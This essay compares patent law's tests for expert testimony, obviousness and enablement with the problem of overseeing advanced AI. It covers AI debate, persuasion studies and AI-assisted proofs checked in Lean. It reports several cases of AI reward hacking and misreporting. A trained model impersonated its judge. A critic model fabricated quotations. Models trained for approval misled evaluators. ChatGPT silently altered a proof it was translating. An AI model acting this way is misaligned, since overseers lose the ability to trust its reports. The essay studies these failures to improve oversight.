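The Federal Circuit's decision in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) shows the kind of error a judge can find when screening expert testimony. A jury had awarded EcoFactor about $20 million after finding that Google's Nest thermostats infringed its patent. EcoFactor's damages expert, David Kennedy, testified that three other companies had agreed to pay a particular rate per unit, and called this "really my area as a licensing expert to say". The licences did not support him. In one, only EcoFactor described the rate as reasonable, and the payment clause described the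 lump sum as "not based upon sales". In another, the licensee expressly did not accept the rate as reasonable. The Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages and criticised the trial judge for admitting the testimony without giving reasons.

Two of the ten judges disagreed in part. According to RPX's *Expert Testimony Inadmissible Where Critical Fact Contradicts Evidence*, they warned in separate opinions that the majority had confused the judge's role as gatekeeper with the jury's role. The judge decides whether an expert's opinion is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and the jury decides whether to believe it. Two experts can therefore calculate different royalties from the same facts and both testify.

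The judges in *EcoFactor* could find the fault in the expert's testimony because they know how to read a contract. But if an expert testifies that a skilled chemist would have tried a certain solvent, there may be no document that settles the point. The judge can then check whether the expert gave reasons, but may be unable to tell whether the reasons are good.

### What the rules leave unsolved

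Each side normally chooses and pays its own experts, and looks for people whose opinions help its case. Those opinions may be sincere but unrepresentative, because the jury never hears from the experts the lawyers consulted but did not hire. Many experts are also far more skilled than an ordinary practitioner, and may easily see what most people in the field would have missed. They have also all seen the invention, which exposes them to hindsight bias.

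The Supreme Court's traditional remedies for shaky testimony are vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof. Cross-examination can bring out a fact the expert ignored or a gap in the expert's experience. It is less likely to reveal hindsight bias, because the expert may not notice it. The lawyer also has to know what to ask, so each side usually needs its own expert to prepare the questions.

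American federal judges can also appoint an expert. This prevents the parties from picking the most favourable witness, but the court's expert still knows the invention and may be unusually skilled. Lay judges may defer more readily to a neutral expert and so miss that expert's mistakes. The court could reduce hindsight bias by first giving its expert only the problem and the prior art, as Mandel proposed for juries.

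Experiments with AI advisers test a similar choice by comparing a lay judge who can question one expert with a lay judge who hears an expert on each side.

### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *AI debate* in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Developers can train the models by rewarding the winner. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

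Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a code review:

1. One model writes a large change to a program.
2. A second model objects that one function gives the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first model traces the calculation and cites the documentation of a library, a piece of ready-made code that the function uses.
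4. The second model replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library.
5. The judge looks up the version.

The judge can settle this dispute without understanding the rest of the program, much as the judges in *EcoFactor* settled theirs by reading the licences. Debate may help an overseer make a correct decision about a method, but it does not enable them to understand the method or recognize it as sound.

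### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier studies of debate. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

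Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people who were not experts in the subjects under debate. The questions, each with two possible answers, concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. For some participants, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. For comparison, other participants dealt with a single copy that argued for one answer, right or wrong, an arrangement researchers call *consultancy*.

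| What the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate are statistically significant, unlike the change under consultancy. But individual judges who read a debate did not end far above the 50% they would get by guessing. They also started about ten points below the consultancy group, which gave them more mistakes to correct. Debate seems to help, but 57.6% accuracy is much too low for an important decision.

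The voting figures come from regrouping individual judges' answers, not from a separate experiment. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it with each other. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Talking about an AI's method may therefore not help a panel understand it better, although these discussions lasted only three to ten minutes.

Judges were right more often when they felt sure. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers were correct after the debate, rising to 74.0% when the judge reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An organisation could therefore send a case to someone else when the judge reports low confidence.

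Weaker AI models were less dependable judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Discussion also lowered accuracy from 49% to 44% when three copies of one model had to agree. It raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels of seven judges drawn from several models, so discussion seems to help when the judges do not all make the same mistakes.

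### Debate as a training method

A judge's weaknesses matter more in training, because a model has many chances to find and exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The trained model, called Alice, earned reward when the judge accepted its final answer. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

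Without an opponent, Alice learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments impersonating the judge or a critic into its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, a second copy called Bob criticised each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and did not collapse afterwards. Training directly on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This stability is more valuable than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

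Bob also tried to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers limited its criticisms to 50 to 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

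In a separate test, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. An expert may therefore know the right answer and still fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

The main limitation for an overseer who cares about methods is that the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Alice could win with a correct answer reached by a bad argument. Mathematics also has checkable results, but overseers need debate most where results are hard to check.

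Debate may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method's success rate fell as the system grew stronger.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can also win with an argument whose error nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and illustrate it with prime numbers.

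Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, so Alice splits those numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob points to 89, and the judge confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

Now suppose the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. Both models can quickly verify that it is not prime, but neither can factor it in any practical amount of time. Alice again divides the candidate factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he guesses, his chance of picking the right range is 1 in 10. Alice then divides that range into ten more, so his chance of guessing correctly in both rounds is 1 in 100. To the judge, Bob appears unable to support his objection.

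Such arguments have also appeared in debate experiments without anyone designing them. An AI system might produce one by accident if it split a plan into hundreds of claims that each seemed reasonable.

One reply is to require debaters to write out the complete argument, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection. An honest debater can then win without an impossible search. But the model in the code review would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, which gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

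Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate* instead. Alice still divides the problem into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates how likely each claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob could give each range a 90% chance of being empty. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she cannot reliably show that any of his estimates is badly wrong, and she gets very little reward.

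"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator, Bob, can win on average against a dishonest prover, Alice, with a similar amount of computation. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, most studies still support the drug even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be wrong.

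The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. This mistake is safe but could be serious, because a long proof in which any false step ruins the conclusion may be too fragile to pass, and some of an AI's most original methods might have that form. The guarantee is also a mathematical result that depends on a human judging the last small claim correctly.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Debate helps a judge only if the truth gives a debater some advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy made little difference to how persuasive an argument was. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it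 again.

Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems beat them by another 4.6 points. Even after 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, it beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person than a neutral chat, and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

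The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

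Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer who has to approve a plan on the same day must decide before the effect has had time to fade.

The experiments tested opinions about policy and charity, not technical claims, and an engineer reviewing a design may be harder to mislead. Nobody argued against the AI in these conversations either. The results are therefore a strong reason not to trust a single fluent adviser, but a weaker objection to debate, where an opponent can point out false claims. They also support a word limit, which stopped Bob from overwhelming the judge and removed the AI's advantage over human debaters. However, a short reply may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

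Judging arguments by their quality is not a safe alternative. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded judges better when they argued for what they believed. But in direct comparisons, arguments against a model's beliefs received higher ratings, especially for clarity and relevance. An overseer who rewards the clearest explanation may therefore favour one the model does not believe.

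### When an AI explains its own method

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who decides whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. An overseer who asks an AI system to explain its method and then approves or rejects it is in the same position. The system has much the same weaknesses as a party's expert witness. Its training may have rewarded it for winning approval, it may be far more capable than an ordinary practitioner, and it already knows its own solution. The overseer also has no opposing expert unless someone provides one.

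Judges in earlier experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. These experiments exaggerate the everyday risk, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer to argue for half the time. If a system is right 95 times in 100, an overseer who believes everything it says will also be right 95 times in 100. But the review adds nothing, because that overseer will approve all five mistakes.

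It is safer to treat the explanation as a list of claims to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* measures the reliability of a check by how often it passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

The checks are not independent if the system's own explanation determines what the overseer looks at. A system that leaves out an awkward fact can pass every check on the facts it mentions. The overseer could ask a second model, preferably from another developer, to find the weakest claim and say how to test it. Both models' arguments should be subject to a length limit. Panel members should vote separately before they discuss the case. The panel should also record which claims it tested and which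 it accepted on trust, so that a later reviewer can tell how much of its approval depends on the system's untested claims.

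## Whether skilled people can follow a method once it is shown to them

A panel can test several of an AI system's claims and still be unable to follow its method. Patent law's obviousness test will not reveal this, because unexpected methods and unrecognizable ones are different things. The argument for separating them has three premises:

1. Competent people can follow some methods that they would never have proposed. In Mandel's experiment, few students expected a solution to the problem of teaching people to pitch a baseball, but anyone can understand a ball with finger positions marked on it.
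2. Competent people cannot vouch for some methods that they would have proposed.
3. Overseers have to say what they would have proposed before they see a solution, but they can only show that they follow it afterwards.

If the first two premises hold, neither property implies the other. If the third holds, no single question can measure both.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an example from mathematics. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Their proof follows a route that experts expected, building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that it leads to an exact one. Tao finds the general strategy broadly clear, but thinks the paper needs more work to become a proper,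 professionally written proof.

An overseer approves a method's details as well as its strategy. Even if experts recognize this method and find only its details hard to follow, they could miss a mistake on page 90 that makes the result wrong, however sensible the strategy.

### Enablement

Enablement is the patent rule closest to testing whether skilled people can follow a method once it is shown to them. A patent must describe the invention fully enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use it without undue experimentation. Golden (2024) explains in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective* that the rule gives the public substantial information before the patent expires and helps people use the invention freely afterwards.

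*In re Wands*, a Federal Circuit decision from 1988, lists eight factors for deciding whether experimentation is undue:

- how much experimentation the invention requires
- how much guidance the patent gives
- whether it includes working examples
- the nature of the invention
- the state of the prior art
- the skill of people in the field
- how predictable the field is
- how broad the patent's claims are

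The invention was a test for hepatitis B that used a certain type of antibody. The inventors had produced 143 promising cell lines, fully tested nine of them and found that four made suitable antibodies. The patent office treated the untested lines as failures, which put the success rate below 3%. The court counted four successes out of nine. It also noted that people in this field expected to screen many cell lines, so the work was laborious but routine.

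A patent must also explain how to make and use everything it claims. In Amgen v. Sanofi (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Amgen's claim to every antibody that attaches to certain parts of the protein PCSK9 and blocks it. Amgen had given the structure of only 26. To find the others, a skilled person would have to generate and screen new antibodies, or alter known ones and test them. The Court held that this left skilled people to do the research themselves, and that "the more one claims, the more one must enable". An AI overseer needs a similar rule. A panel that has followed a method through 26 examples may approve those examples, but it has not shown that it can follow the method everywhere the system might use it.

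When skilled people have good reason to doubt that an invention works, the patent office can demand a demonstration. Joseph Newman applied for a patent on a machine that supposedly produced more energy than it consumed. A trial judge made him submit it to the National Bureau of Standards, which tested it and found that it produced less energy than it consumed. In *Newman v. Quigg*, decided in 1989, the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal of a patent. It also said that inventors need not know how or why their inventions work, as long as they teach others how to get the result.

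Enablement requires less than recognition. A baker can follow a recipe and get a good loaf without knowing why the dough rises, and Yudkowsky's tenth-century householder might have built an air conditioner from instructions that were detailed enough. A demonstration can likewise settle doubts about a result, as it eventually did for Adams's battery, without showing what the method would do in other conditions.

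### Should both tests use the same skilled person?

Patent scholars disagree about whether the person a patent must teach should be the same as the person used to judge whether the invention was obvious. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen would use a researcher to judge obviousness and a user to judge enablement, which is whether the patent teaches the invention well enough. The user would lack researchers' informal know-how and be worse at filling gaps in a description, so patents would have to explain more than they do now.

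Golden finds the case for this split unpersuasive, and Timothy Holbrook and Mark Janis also question it in a published reply. One of the pair has argued that obviousness is really a form of enablement, because the public effectively possesses an invention that earlier documents already teach. On this view, the tests differ mainly in what the skilled person can read, which is the prior art alone for obviousness and the prior art plus the patent for enablement.

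Golden points out that the Patent Act's enablement test refers to "any person skilled in the art", while its obviousness test refers to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". American courts treat the phrases as equivalent, although Golden can imagine a law that distinguished them. Read literally, "any" might include the least able qualified practitioner.

Using a single standard of skill for obviousness and enablement helps patent law because it stops an inventor from describing skilled people as slow on the first question and quick on the second. In AI oversight, however, the people who judge whether a method was obvious may not be the people who must follow it. A hospital's researchers may be the best people to say which treatments a competent specialist would have proposed, but a ward doctor who approves the AI's plan has to be able to follow it. Even if patent courts should keep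 a single standard, overseers should therefore use a separate one for each test.

### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026, Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's Fable model. The conjecture had been open since 1939, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so someone who knows roughly where a point started can work backwards from where it ended up. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must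 reverse the first one completely.

The counterexample turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

- P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

School algebra is enough to show that nothing can reverse this map. The point (0, 0, −1/4) gives P = −1/4, Q = 0 and R = 0. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so:

- P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
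- Q = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives the same three numbers. Since three inputs give the same output, nobody could tell from the output which one was used.

The determinant takes some university calculus, and a change of variables makes it easier. Where x is not zero, let u = 1 + xy and r = 2 − 3xy − x²z. The map then becomes much shorter:

- P = (u² + u − u³r) / x²
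- Q = (4u + 2 − 3u²r) / x
- R = xr

In terms of x, u and r, the determinant is 2/x³, because all the terms containing u and r cancel. The change from x, y and z to the new variables has determinant −x³. Multiplying the two gives −2, the determinant in terms of x, y and z. This determinant is a polynomial, so it also equals −2 where x is zero, and the conjecture is false for three variables. The case of two variables is still open.

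Tao (2026) writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the map in its original form looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant of such a map has 1,329 coefficients that could have been non-zero, and all of them vanish. Each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 adjustable coefficients, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

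This case supports the first premise. The map was unexpected, but within two days other mathematicians had explained it geometrically, and Tao had written an account that explained most of what had seemed miraculous about it. The case also shows that a checkable result need not come with a recognizable method. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described understanding as making something fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea.

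The shorter formulas let a reader make a few predictions beyond the original example. If r = 0 and u = −1/2, then Q and R are zero and P = −1/(4x²), which is the same for x and −x. A reader who sees this can predict another three points that have the same output, namely (0, 0, −1/16), (2, −3/4, 13/8) and (−2, 3/4, 13/8). Someone who had only checked the original example could not predict them.

### The Riemann proof

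The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released his proof, made with Claude, of the hypothesis and a generalized form of it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

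Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the day after the release, answers each of them:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
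| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs matched the theorem to the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? | Several separately written checkers accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. |

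Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that further checks found the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The hypothesis is therefore true.

People used machines to answer the last three questions but had to answer the first themselves. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis excludes the point s = 1 as well as the trivial zeros. To see that excluding s = 1 is harmless, a reader has to know that the zeta function has no value there, and that Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

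Mathematicians wrote this statement before the proof existed, as part of the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that Alpöge also proved four propositions that the release itself defines. People had to read those afresh, but they are short and sit in a single file.

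People therefore had to judge only a few lines, while machines checked 17 million. The result could be checked, but nobody could yet follow the whole method. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Mathematicians recognize the method as sound only because Lean accepted the proof. Without the proof checkers, they could not have told it from a copy with a subtle error. A theorem can still be accepted on this basis, but most of the plans that AI systems propose have no such checker.

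#### How readable the proof has become

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition and found no errors.

Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one file in the original contained comments, while the readable edition has extensive notes and guides for human readers. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by automatically deleting unused code, but this would have removed at most 8% of it. They also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the mathematical tools for it. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This is probably too low, because it assumes that each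 line contains as much as in the original, and programmers who aim for the shortest code tend to fit more into each line.

Other people have written guides. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and summarises the route:

1. Establish an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would break this limit.
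3. Use a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left.

The last two steps are well understood, but the first is difficult. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page draft guide with help from three AI systems. It shows how the hypothesis follows from the main limit, but it reduces that limit to thirteen further hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them. With these guides, a number theorist in late November could follow the end of the argument but still had to trust the machines for the hardest part. Skilled people can therefore come to follow a method one part at a time, and which parts they can follow can change within days.

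### When the explanation and the method differ

A readable guide helps an overseer only if it describes the method the system used. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a breakdown in the Navier-Stokes equations. Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians were confident the result was correct because Lean had checked it. OpenAI also published a readable proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two versions did not match. One lemma in the readable proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it proves less. In a later passage about pressure, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no assurance about the readable proof, though they accept that the Lean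 code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the readable proof is wrong.

They show how this can happen with a much simpler example. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. An AI that translates a proof in this way keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. If the original proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it, and nothing in the process tests whether the code still follows the original.

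The two mismatches in OpenAI's proof may be easy to repair. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about the worst case, and they were still able to compare these two texts with some help from an AI model. But an overseer who reads a convincing explanation and then sees that the code passed its checks may have looked at two different arguments. A test of recognition should therefore use the code, plan or proof itself.

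A readable argument can still be unsound. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis, written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. The draft shows how hard it is to notice a fault in a long argument, even for people who know the subject well.

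Experts can also reject correct work. If a panel of physicists marks an AI's calculation against their own mistaken solution, they will count a correct answer as wrong. Such a panel should recheck both answers when they disagree, rather than assume the AI is wrong. If the physicists accept the correction once they see it, they will have recognized a step they did not expect.

### Can people learn an AI's methods?

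Lisa Schut and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 that tested whether experts can learn from a program that outplays them. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, for concepts that rarely appear in human games. They kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its answers than before.

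The grandmasters' improvement in Schut and colleagues' study is encouraging because they had to apply what they had learned to positions they had not seen. But there were only four grandmasters, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also filtered out concepts that were hard to teach. The study therefore suggests that teaching can make some unexpected methods recognizable, but it does not show how many.

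Asking people whether an explanation convinced them would be a much worse measure. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval for their answers to reading questions and programming problems. Evaluators had three to ten minutes for each judgement. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The evaluators might have done better with more time, though many real overseers work just as quickly.

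### A recognition test

Overseers who recognize a method as sound should be able to do things that people who merely find it convincing cannot. After an explanation, they could try three tasks:

- **Reproduce.** They apply the method to a changed version of the problem, without the system's help. This is close to enablement and to Buzzard's idea of regenerating a result.
- **Predict.** They say what the method will do in new cases, including cases where it should fail, much as the grandmasters had to find moves in new positions.
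- **Find planted faults.** They examine several copies of the solution, some of which contain deliberate errors, and say which copies are sound.

Someone who only knows the recipe might manage the first task, and someone with a good feel for the pattern might manage the second. The third is closest to an overseer's real job. An organisation could run the test as follows:

1. Before anyone reads the explanation, the organisation decides who will take the test, how long they have and what counts as a pass. The *Wands* factors can help to set the time, since an unpredictable field or a very general method calls for more study.
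2. Someone outside the panel prepares the new cases and the faulty copies from the solution itself, not from the system's explanation of it.
3. The overseers study the explanation and ask questions.
4. They complete the tasks separately, and then discuss any disagreements.
5. Similar people who have not seen the explanation try the prediction task. If they do just as well, the cases were too easy to show anything.

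The fault task needs enough copies to make passing by luck unlikely. An overseer who guesses whether each of ten copies is sound has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. With four copies, the chance of guessing all of them correctly is about 6%.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate roughly how many real faults the panel of overseers has missed. Suppose the panel finds eight of ten planted faults and four real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those four are about 80% of the real faults, so the panel has probably missed one. It may have missed more, because a capable system's own mistakes are likely to be subtler than those a colleague invents.

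Planting a realistic fault usually requires someone who understands the method, and for the most difficult methods nobody may. If the method is a proof written in Lean, a program can make small changes to it and keep those that the checker rejects, which are then known faults even if nobody understands the argument. The organisation would have to discard changes that look like typing errors, since anyone could spot them. Medical plans and business strategies have no such checker, so the test is hardest to build for this kind of work, even though overseers need it most there.

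A panel may fail the test because the explanation is bad, so failure does not prove that a method is beyond competent people. In August 2026, Alpöge announced a solution to a long-standing problem about the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages that he had written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written", Quanta Magazine reported. A panel that fails should get a better explanation, more time or better-qualified members before it calls a method unrecognizable. It should also record the date, since a later guide may change the answer.

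Long solutions need a separate test for each part. For the Riemann proof, a number theorist with the November guides might have passed the tests on the last two steps and failed the one on the first. The panel also needs at least one task about how the parts fit together, because its members could pass the test for every part and still miss a fault in how the parts connect. This task could use a copy of the solution in which every part is sound but one relies on a condition that another does not guarantee.

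## Skilled people with AI tools, and computer models of skilled people

In the recognition test, overseers must work without help from the system they are judging, but most will have other AI tools, as will colleagues who list their own approaches before anyone sees the answer. An organisation therefore has to decide whether its competent practitioner works alone or with AI. Patent lawyers disagree on the same question about the skilled person.

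### The argument that everything will become obvious

Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious* makes the boldest case for counting AI. The skilled person represents the average worker in a field. If average workers come to use machines that can invent, inventing becomes part of their ordinary work, and patents on the results reward inventions that would have been made anyway. Abbott concludes that the standard has to rise as the machines improve.

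He would start by adding the technologies that people in the field use to the *GPAC* factors for setting the level of skill. Once inventive machines become the standard way to do research in a field, a machine would take the skilled person's place. An examiner or judge would then have to:

1. find out how widely people in the field use inventive machines
2. if such machines are standard, choose the one that best represents the average worker
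3. decide whether that machine would find the invention obvious

Applicants would have to disclose when a machine had done work that would make a person an inventor, which would help the patent office with the first step. People will struggle with the last step, which requires reasoning about what would be obvious to a machine. Abbott suggests testing instead whether standard machines can reproduce the invention easily enough.

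Patents would not disappear at once. An inventor might still earn one by having an unusual insight, building a machine that outperforms the standard ones or, most likely in Abbott's view, owning data that nobody else can use. But if computers can become more intelligent without limit, every invention may one day be obvious to the computers in common use. Abbott thinks society may then no longer need patents to encourage invention.

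Written Description (2018), a patent law blog, doubted that this standard would make decisions more predictable or better, which it took to be the standard's claimed benefits. The doubt about predictability seems justified, because reproducing an invention is an objective test only after everyone has agreed on which machine to use, how to word the problem and how close the machine's answer has to be.

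### The case for a human standard

*The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026) collects objections from drug companies and some scholars to assuming that the skilled person has AI tools. Some companies argue that a person with such tools has extraordinary skill, whereas the legal test is based on a person of ordinary skill. The American drug industry's trade association told the patent office that AI drug discovery was recent and still highly experimental. The scholar John Villasenor notes that the most advanced tools are often too expensive for most inventors. Chemists may also use one model to generate a molecule and another to improve it, which makes it hard to say what "the tool" is.

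Most of these are objections to acting too early. Ni replies that American courts already let the skilled person use advanced techniques once they are well known. In *In re Kubin* (2009), the Federal Circuit held that reliable methods of copying and reading genes had made a once unpredictable result predictable. Treating AI differently after it becomes routine in a field would be odd.

In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) accepts that AI will raise the standard but argues that some inventions will stay above it. Perritt thinks AI can imitate Thomas Edison's methodical experiments but cannot have a sudden insight like Nikola Tesla's idea for an electric motor. That limit on AI is hard to defend after the AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Tao thought a brute-force search would almost certainly have missed. The counterexample may or may not have come from a flash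 of insight, but finding it was not the routine work to which Perritt would confine machines.

Perritt advises patent lawyers to identify the parts of an invention that came from inspiration, but this would also be difficult in practice. Lawyers would have no better way to do it than judges had in the 1940s, when the Supreme Court required an invention to show a "flash of creative genius". Critics found that requirement vague because it depended on the inventor's state of mind, and Congress abandoned it in 1952. Perritt does not propose to bring it back.

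Ni also describes how AI could make the test too lenient. Companies keep their best models and data secret, and secret information is not prior art, so the skilled person has only public tools while the real inventor has better ones. An invention that was easy for the company that made it may then look surprising. An outside panel that reviews an AI developer's work could make the same mistake if the developer's staff use stronger models than the panel can.

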